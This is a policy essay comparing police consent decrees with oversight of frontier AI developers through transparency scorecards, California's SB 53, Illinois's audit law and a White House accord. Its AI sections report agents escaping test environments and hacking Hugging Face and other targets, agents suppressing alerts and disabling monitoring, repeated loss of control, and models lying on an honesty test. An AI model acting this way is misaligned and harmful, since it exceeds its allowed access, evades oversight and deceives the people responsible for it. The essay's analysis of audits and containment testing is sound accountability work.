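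The George W. Bush administration preferred letters to decrees, so some departments probably got a letter because of who was president and might have got a decree a few years earlier or later. This reduces one kind of selection bias and makes the comparison between letters and decrees a little fairer. But it also means that most of the letters come from one period, when other things about policing were different too.

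Devi and Fryer (2020), in *Policing the Police*, studied crime instead of killings by officers, and their results were less encouraging. Homicides and total crime fell after most investigations. But both rose after investigations that followed a widely publicised death, in cities including Baltimore and Chicago, with almost 900 more homicides than they would otherwise have expected. Their preferred explanation is that officers did much less police work. In Chicago, contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after officials announced the investigation.

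The death, the protests and the investigation came close together in these cities, so it is hard to say how much of the change the investigation caused. Still, the study raises the possibility that a police department under pressure may kill fewer people partly by doing less policing, which cannot be tested with Goh's figures. Campbell, who studied the 2011 federal investigation of Seattle's police, writes that it is still unclear whether oversight can reduce policing without increasing crime.

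Chicago also shows that having a monitor is not enough. The Illinois attorney general sued the city in 2017, and the resulting consent decree took effect in March 2019 with a monitor appointed the same day, according to the Independent Monitoring Team's *Independent Monitoring Report 2* (2020). The Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* found no appreciable effect on police conduct or on public opinion of the department. The institute, a conservative think tank sceptical of such decrees, suggests that the city may have been unwilling to reform or may have made its main reforms before the decree began. If the reforms came first, the lawsuit could still deserve some credit, because a city that expects a court order has a reason to start early.

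Formal compliance has also been slow. In October 2026, more than seven years after the decree took effect, Chicago's police were in full compliance with 32% of it, according to WTTW News' *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026).

### Louisville and Minneapolis after May 2025

The 2020 police killings of Breonna Taylor in Louisville and George Floyd in Minneapolis led to federal investigations. The Justice Department found that police in both cities routinely violated people's rights, and both cities agreed to consent decrees in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Louisville's would have put a federal judge in charge of dozens of changes for up to five years, according to Louisville Public Media (2025). But judges had not approved either agreement when Donald Trump returned to office.

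On 21 May 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it would drop both cases "with prejudice", meaning it could not bring them again. It argued that the investigators had mistaken statistical disparities for intentional discrimination, and that the decrees went far beyond the alleged misconduct and might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The objection to cost is reasonable, since decrees can last more than a decade and the evidence that they work is mixed. But the department made this decision under new leadership, with the same evidence about what Louisville's police had done as it had in December.

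The Justice Department also retracted its findings against both cities and six other agencies, including the police in Phoenix and Memphis. That weakened the reputational pressure as well as the legal pressure, because a police chief could now tell critics that the auditor had withdrawn its findings. Most of the eight had never reached a decree.

This reversal was unusually complete, but it was not the first. In November 2018, shortly before he left office, Attorney General Jeff Sessions signed a memo restricting consent decrees, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Biden administration rescinded that policy, CBS News reported. Sahan Journal notes that the first Trump administration opened only one investigation of this kind, in Springfield, Massachusetts, and that the resulting decree was not signed until Biden was president. A police department that expects the policy to change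 after the next election has a reason to delay expensive reforms until then.

A decree is much harder to abandon once a judge has approved it. Mann (2026) reported in *Officer shortage, backlog of misconduct cases holding up Baltimore Police consent decree* that in October 2026 a federal judge praised the progress of Baltimore's police but refused to release them from supervision until the city dealt with its officer shortage and overhauled its disciplinary system. Chicago has a different protection, because its decree came from a state lawsuit and does not depend on the Justice Department.

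Minneapolis also had a second enforcer, Minnesota's human rights department, whose court-ordered agreement with the city remained in force. Harmeet Dhillon, who ran the Justice Department's civil rights division, called the agreement more than sufficient, according to KAXE's *Trump DOJ dismisses investigations of police in several cities including Minneapolis* (2025).

Louisville had no such agreement. Its mayor promised to continue the reforms and published a 214-page plan called the Community Commitment. The city also hired its own monitor. In November 2026, eighteen months later, the police had completed the policy review in one of 13 areas, use of force, according to The Louisville Focal's *Louisville's Police Reform Plan Lags* (2026). The monitor had not received a new draft in nine areas, and the city council had still not passed the plan. The monitor blamed a staff shortage and said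 slow progress was common in the first year.

She may be right, since a court order did not produce quick compliance in Chicago either. But if Louisville's police stop sending drafts, the monitor can only report it, whereas a monitor under a decree could go to the judge. The city's police inspector general told a conference in November 2026 that he had no power to enforce his recommendations either, according to The Louisville Focal's *Louisville's police watchdog says LMPD can ignore his findings* (2026).

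Louisville and Minneapolis now offer a rare chance to study whether court oversight makes a difference. Both lost the prospect of a federal decree on the same day, after similar findings and protests, but Minneapolis is still under court oversight. Researchers could track the use of force, complaints and crime in both cities over the next few years. Two cities are too few to settle the question, and Minneapolis had a head start, but a widening gap between them would be some evidence that the oversight matters.

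## Frontier AI developers under public scorecards and the first state laws

Louisville's police monitor can publish a finding but cannot make the police act on it. Until January 2026, outsiders who assessed frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, were in much the same position. They could score and rank the companies, but no American statute dealt specifically with how these companies handled catastrophic risks until California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came into force that month. Largely the same companies have now experienced a period of publicity alone and almost a year of publicity backed by a statute.

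### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in October 2023, is one of the few scorecards to follow AI companies over several years. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products. The index has 100 indicators, each covering something a company could make public, such as how much computing power it used for training or whether outsiders evaluated the model's risks. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) says the aim is to encourage developers to share more, so the index was designed to apply reputational pressure, and it compares rivals side by side as Gender Shades did.

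Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the results of all three editions:

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers searched public documents, and companies could contest their scores | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Every company submitted a report | 58 | 85 |
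| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers searched for information on the other six | 41 | 95 |

The researchers changed how they gathered information in 2024 and what they asked about in 2025, so it is less clear than it first appears that naming the companies worked for a few months and then stopped.

The rise in 2024 was partly real. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and several set up internal processes to do so. But *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored only the 14 developers that sent a report, out of 19 asked, so the least willing companies dropped out of the average. Being asked directly may also have mattered as much as being ranked. Some of the new information was that a company had not used human workers to create its training data, which it may never have thought to publish unasked.

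The first two editions used the same 100 indicators. For the third, the researchers merged some, split others and added new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. For each method of acquiring data, for example, a company now had to name its five main sources. A company that published the same information as before could therefore get a different score.

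The list of companies changed too. xAI and Midjourney, both new to the index, scored 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 45.5, so they account for roughly 5 points of the 17-point drop.

The new indicators do not easily explain all of the decline. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports in both years and were scored on the same new indicators, yet Amazon lost 2 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Harder questions would explain a general drop better than such a wide spread, although the new questions may have suited Amazon's existing disclosures better than Meta's. Some disclosures also stopped. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer with a high score, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

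Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five companies in the index that belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. If so, R in the first section's rule would be large for a company about to come last and close to zero for one that could move from seventh to fourth. This explanation seems plausible, and it is less encouraging than Gender Shades, where each company had reason to match the best performer.

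Another difference is that more accurate gender labels made a better product, while publishing the sources of training data can help people who want to sue. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the copyright case mentioned in the first section. Training data is one of the subjects companies disclose least about, probably in part because of the threat of such lawsuits.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them.

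The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13% (four indicators). The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Their average score for this was 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might sensibly keep its security arrangements secret, and some of the signatories do little model development. A high score should not have reassured anyone either. OpenAI had the best score, but in July 2026 its models escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. None of the 30 indicators measured how well a company contained its models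 during tests, so the score was not a forecast of such an incident.

The study also does not show that the promises changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they made those promises. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, companies that were already large and may have done much of this work anyway. The study shares two authors and its general method with the transparency index, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence. Its recommendations include precise commitments and a public progress report, perhaps six months after companies sign, which would at least give later researchers a basis for comparison.

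### A late framework and the model that followed it

A promise with a deadline is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised to maintain and follow safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out the risk levels it will watch for and what it will do if a model reaches them. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders. The company published a fuller version that August, six months past its deadline, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher's account comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies and campaigns for stricter rules.

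xAI's August framework set an unusually clear limit by ruling out deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

Criticism may have helped produce the document, although xAI had promised it anyway. The criticism did not make the company comply with it the next week. The later 49% could reflect a real improvement, but tuning the model to the test would also produce a result just under the limit. An outside retest with new questions could help show which happened.

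Google's exchange with the same watchdog was quicker. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that further evaluations had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its tests. The watchdog concluded that users had probably had Gemini 3.1 Pro for seven days before its card was published. Google would most likely have published the card with the new product anyway, so its publication is poor evidence that the watchdog's questions made a difference.

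All of these checks rely mainly on what companies publish about themselves. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures conduct more directly by tracking how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. It is far too new to show whether a bad result leads a company to fix the problem. But it provides the baseline that the face analysis audit lacked for Amazon and Kairos, and Gray Swan could test each company's next model on scenarios the company has not seen.

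### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year
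- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which stay confidential
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it.

The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. The penalty for breaking these rules is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

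Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026. That is about $2.3 million an hour, so the largest penalty for one violation would equal about 26 minutes of revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the law does not specify how to count violations, and New York City's hiring law has the same problem. If the penalty were the only pressure, a company of that size would not delay a major release by a day, even if enforcement were certain.

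The law does not set a minimum standard for the framework. A company decides which risks are too high and may revise that decision later, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. It must describe how it uses outside assessors but does not have to undergo an audit, which a newer Illinois law requires.

There is a reasonable case for a law as light as SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency should come first because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies that understand the technology choose their own methods and disclose them, and the state checks their claims. On that view, the fair test of SB 53's first year is whether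 the state learned what it needed to know, not whether models became safer. The report concludes that California must still strengthen outside assessment and the reporting of serious incidents.

### Frameworks before and after January 2026

Major AI developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, as the legislature noted in the law's text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all had one before January 2026, and Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for a count of 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Companies may have made some of the late updates in anticipation of the law.

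The law made the promises enforceable in court. When xAI released its coding model in August 2025, critics could only complain. If xAI had released it in 2026, under a framework published to comply with SB 53, the attorney general could have asked a court whether the release broke the 50% limit.

That gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and its Responsible Scaling Policy was the most detailed framework any developer had. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes the new document as significantly thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards tied to them. The detailed promises stayed in the older policy, which the law did not enforce.

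In February 2026, Anthropic removed that older policy's central promise, to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic could not keep such commitments on its own while competitors raced ahead.

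Competition, not SB 53, seems to have driven that decision. But the case shows that requiring a company to follow its own rules can achieve little when the company may choose which of them are legally binding. I have some sympathy with the argument that a modest promise a company keeps is worth more than an ambitious one it abandons, but the argument would be stronger if someone outside the company checked that it kept the modest one.

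The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar duties on the companies that have signed it, so California's SB 53 does not account for all the changes in documents. Nobody has measured a reduction in risk from the models and traced it to SB 53. The law has produced documents and made some of them enforceable, which is closer to an announcement than to a changed product on the scale from the first section.

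### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Such safeguards protect against a model that deceives its users, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

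OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods). It said tests and its own experts' judgement had shown no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

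Critics attacked both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The group also pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

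SB 53 excuses a statement made reasonably and in good faith but has no matching exception for a company that fails to follow its framework, so OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not necessarily protect it. A court would still have to interpret the framework, which OpenAI wrote. Letting companies write the standard weakens the law, because vague wording helps them both when they decide what to do and when they are accused of a breach.

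The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed. OpenAI had published its interpretation of the rule in the model's safety report. There is no public sign that the complaint led OpenAI to add the disputed safeguards.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. But California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

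The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
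3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. Only the fourth situation could plausibly apply, and it would require proof of both deception against OpenAI and a higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company need not involve either. Under the rule as written, a model can escape, commit what would be a crime if a person did it, and still create no duty to report, as long as the harm stays small.

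That is a poor design for a law meant to produce evidence, because near misses are often the best warning. A workplace inspector who heard only about deaths would learn little about loose guard rails.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's report that the incident also fell outside the law's enforcement rules. But besides its reporting rules, SB 53 requires a company's framework to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use, and it penalises a company for breaking its framework whether or not anyone gets hurt. Whether OpenAI broke that duty would depend on what it promised in its framework about models under test.

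OpenAI revealed the attack without a legal duty to do so, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. This counts in favour of voluntary disclosure, but less than it might seem to, because OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. According to OpenAI's account, as the state later described it, the company learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would not clearly cover an agent that broke into its own developer's systems, although OpenAI also proposed stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting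 around internal controls. The request does not itself fix a test environment, and OpenAI may have made it because it sincerely changed its mind, wanted to help shape the amendment, or preferred rules that also bind competitors.

### California's case against OpenAI

Attorneys general from several states first wrote jointly to OpenAI to demand information about the breach, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced in August 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then opened a formal investigation and served an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with its laws.

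On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two parts of California law:

- Section 17200 and the following sections of the Business and Professions Code prohibit unfair competition, which includes unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards.
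- Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets authorised public officers act to end a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's way of developing and testing models endangers the public at large.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California wants the court to impose civil penalties, make the company give up profits from the conduct, and order it to end the nuisance and change its practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

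SB 53 does not appear in that heading, but it could still come up because California's unfair competition law allows the state to rely on breaches of other statutes. SB 53 provides only for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, a court that finds a nuisance can order a company to change how it operates and punish it for disobeying. Such an order would put OpenAI in a position closer to Meta's under its housing settlement than to that of a company facing a small fine.

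No court has yet tested the allegations in the complaint. Bonta alleges the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of an escape. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

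If that last figure is accurate, it shows one advantage an investigator has over a scorecard. The transparency index can record that a company has not published something, but it cannot make the company hand it over. But a subpoena does not guarantee a full answer. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports Bonta's accusation that OpenAI obstructed the inquiry by withholding details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it sent mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

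OpenAI disputes that it hides its faults. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the incident, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

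The Federal Trade Commission has also confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).

The steps Pusateri listed came after a public hack and alongside several official investigations, so nobody can credit them to publicity or legal pressure alone. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to users of its chatbot. The steps taken before November cannot have resulted from a court order, and the court has not issued one since.

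It is also unclear how much safer they made the company's testing. Bonta says that in early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that a month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. These candid disclosures deserve credit in a transparency score, but they describe a risk OpenAI was still uncovering more than two months after the attack.

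The problem extends beyond OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. A convincing retest would involve running a comparable model in OpenAI's rebuilt environment, having outsiders look for a way out, and publishing whether the monitors caught the attempt. Nobody appears to have published such a test yet.

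## Designing mandatory audits for frontier AI developers

Nobody has published a retest of OpenAI's rebuilt test environment, but a law could require one. No American law does so yet, though Illinois has come closest. In July 2026 its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which makes the largest AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. In September, six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors too.

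Illinois can fine a company but does not require it to fix the problems an auditor finds, while the White House accord calls for fixes but has no penalties.

### What the Illinois law requires

The law applies above the same thresholds as California's SB 53 and copies most of its duties, including the safety framework that each company writes for itself. The yearly audit is new. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the California or New York laws. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, and works like this:

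1. The company hires an auditor with experience of frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The company gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the job. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and recommends better policies and processes.
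4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

After that, the company doesn't have to adopt the recommendations, respond to them or fix problems by a deadline. The next year's audit is the closest thing to a retest, but the law doesn't require its auditor to revisit the earlier findings.

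The law partly closes this gap by separately requiring a company to follow its own framework. If an auditor reports that a company skipped a test it had promised, the attorney general can begin to build a case. But a dangerous fault that the framework allows is not a deviation from it. Suppose a framework promises to test whether a model can escape from a closed environment but sets no limit on how often it may escape. If the model escapes in 5 of 100 trials, and the company records the result and releases the model, the auditor would have to report that the company had complied.

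Officials may also see less than the auditor did. The company can redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it describes what it removed and why. The attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to hold some, although the text gives officials no clear right to demand one.

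### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this. The internal team and the committee are both supposed to make sure the company fixes any faults.

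President Trump called the White House's safety accord with major AI developers morally binding, but the administration announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

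The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that day, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report in 2029 without missing a deadline.

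| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | All developers above the thresholds | Six signatories |
| Start | January 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Finished audits | Yearly | No date |
| Subject of the audit | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework | Whether internal controls work |
| Repair | The auditor may recommend improvements | The internal team and board committee should ensure it |
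| Who gets the report | The state and the public, with redactions | The board committee |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

The accord is better in two respects. It starts a year earlier, and its audits test whether a control works, which is more useful to know than whether a company followed its own document. The accord also names a specific danger, models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, which three signatories had already reported in their own tests.

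The accord has the same weakness as Meta's voluntary promise to correct job and credit ads. Meta corrected those ads much less than its housing ads, which had a court-supervised target. The accord might still have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception. But Trump did not include the commission among the agencies he said would deal with misuse of AI, so a company has little reason to expect such a case soon.

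Illinois lets a company comply with the state's law by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if the federal rules include independent audits and incident reporting at least as strict as the state's. The accord imposes no legal requirements, so it seems unlikely to qualify.

### The penalty and the price of a delay

The Illinois penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $5.7 million an hour, so the maximum penalties equal about ten and a half minutes of revenue for a first violation and about half an hour for each later one.

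That comparison shows that the company can afford the fine, but whether the fine would change a decision depends on what obeying would cost. Repairing a serious fault may mean holding back a new model. Suppose the new model would raise the company's revenue by 10%, or $5 billion a year. Each day of delay would then cost about $13.7 million, and a two-week delay would cost about $192 million, which is 64 times the maximum penalty of $3 million.

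In the simple rule from the first section, the cost of the delay (C) is $192 million and the fine (F) is $3 million. Even if the company were certain to be fined, it would choose the delay only if it also expected to lose more than $189 million from damage to its reputation. If the chance of a fine were one in two and reputation didn't matter, the fine would have to be more than $384 million for the company to choose the delay.

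These figures overstate the cost of waiting, since revenue is not profit and some customers would buy two weeks later. But even a tenth of that cost would be more than six times the penalty. A rival's release during the same two weeks would raise the cost of waiting.

The state could also allege many violations. It would have to prove 65 to exceed $192 million, at $1 million for the first and $3 million for each one after. Like SB 53, the law has no rule for counting violations.

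Illinois has one rule that resembles a licence condition. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement gives details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but the rule does not make permission to operate depend on safety. Operating without a statement costs $1,000 a day.

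### Why strangers' losses put little pressure on a developer

Like people living downstream of a paper mill, most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, so they could not take their business elsewhere.

Suppose a fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $20 billion of damage over the next year. The expected damage is $20 million, so a $10 million repair is worthwhile for society. But if the company expects to bear only 5% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its expected loss is $1 million, so it leaves the fault alone. If an auditor publishes the fault, leaving it unrepaired becomes more embarrassing for the company, but not necessarily more expensive.

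An audit finding about a dangerous ability can attract buyers. A model that is unusually good at finding ways into computer systems is also useful to companies that want to test their own. Gender Shades, by contrast, reported that software mistook women for men, an error that is of no use to buyers.

Publicity may still do more for AI safety than it did for pollution. Frontier developers depend on scarce researchers who can resign and on corporate customers who worry about their own security. Investors may also react if they expect courts to make the developer pay damages. According to a Reuters report cited by Duball, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of legal claims that could be significant and unpredictable. But this pressure from investors depends on the law, because they would have much less to worry about without a realistic chance that a court would award damages to third parties.

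### Drafting a better audit law

An audit law should require auditors to measure what the models and their safeguards do, because audits that check documents tend to produce better documents, as the first audits under the Digital Services Act did. To test containment, an outside team could try to get a model out of its test environment and record how often the model escapes and how often the monitors detect the attempt. Showing that escapes are rare takes many trials. If a model never escapes in 100 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of trials. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without an escape.

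Each serious finding needs a deadline for repair. Tesla, for example, used the name Autopilot for years while California investigated, but dropped it within about two months of an order that set a deadline. The time allowed should depend on the fault, since a company can replace a stolen password in an hour but might take months to retrain a model. The auditor could propose the date and an authority could confirm it. If the fault is dangerous, use of the model could be limited in the meantime.

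Someone with direct access then has to repeat the measurement, because a reviewer who sees only the company's totals, as Guidehouse did with Meta, can confirm the arithmetic but miss a fault in the data. Illinois's law gives auditors access to "materials" but specifies only unredacted copies of what the company publishes. A court might read the word broadly enough to include the models themselves, but explicitly listing unreleased models, test environments, logs and staff interviews in the law would be safer. The auditor should also choose some of the test cases without telling the company, which could otherwise tune the model to them.

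The published report should include the finding, the company's reply and the result of the retest, because a New York employer can quietly withhold a bad audit, while X had to reject its auditor's advice in public. Each company's result should be published separately and under its name. The auditor can withhold the exact method of an attack until the repair is in place and include a short note that it has done so.

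Penalties need to escalate, up to a hold on deployment. A hold took Cruise's driverless cars off the road the same day, and in the example above it would cost the company $13.7 million a day. The hold should cover only the faulty model or use. For instance, if a model is dangerous only when it runs unsupervised with internet access, the authority could suspend that mode and let the company keep selling the rest.

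Finally, the enforcer needs staff and should not be the only one able to go to court. Minneapolis police, for example, remained under a state agreement after the federal government abandoned its own case. Illinois handles staffing well by charging developers for the cost of administering its law, so its agency should not have to compete with schools and roads for money. But only the attorney general can sue over a failed audit or a broken framework, and the law rules out private lawsuits under it. An attorney general who is busy or sympathetic to the industry could ignore every audit report.

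Private plaintiffs are finding other ways to sue. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack that relies on a California computer crime statute. More plaintiffs put more pressure on companies but also bring more weak cases. As a compromise, an AI law could follow American clean water law, which lets citizens sue a polluter for breaking its permit but sends any civil penalty to the government. Outsiders could ask a judge to order an overdue audit or repair but could not collect damages.

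### Lawyers, candour and audit reports

The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. Privilege lets a company withhold a document from a court if the document was part of getting legal advice. Cooley's advice is sensible for any one company, but if all companies follow it, engineers will write less down and auditors will have to go through lawyers to reach the people who know where the faults are.

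This objection is serious because much of the danger in a frontier model is visible only to its developer. An auditor who doesn't hear about a strange result in an abandoned experiment will probably never ask for it. Heavy penalties could make the problem worse, because an engineer's frank email could lead to a hold that costs the developer $13.7 million a day.

But removing the penalties from public audits would restore little candour, because publication itself creates much of the legal exposure. Anyone who can sue under another law can use a published finding as evidence, which gives New York employers one reason to withhold poor hiring audits.

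Bank supervision works the opposite way. American examiners can look at nearly anything in a bank, and their agencies can order it to change how it operates. The examination reports stay confidential, though the agencies generally publish their formal orders. This suggests that companies can be fairly open with an inspector who has strong powers, provided most of what they say stays confidential. But this confidentiality also prevents depositors and researchers from seeing whether the examiners are doing their job.

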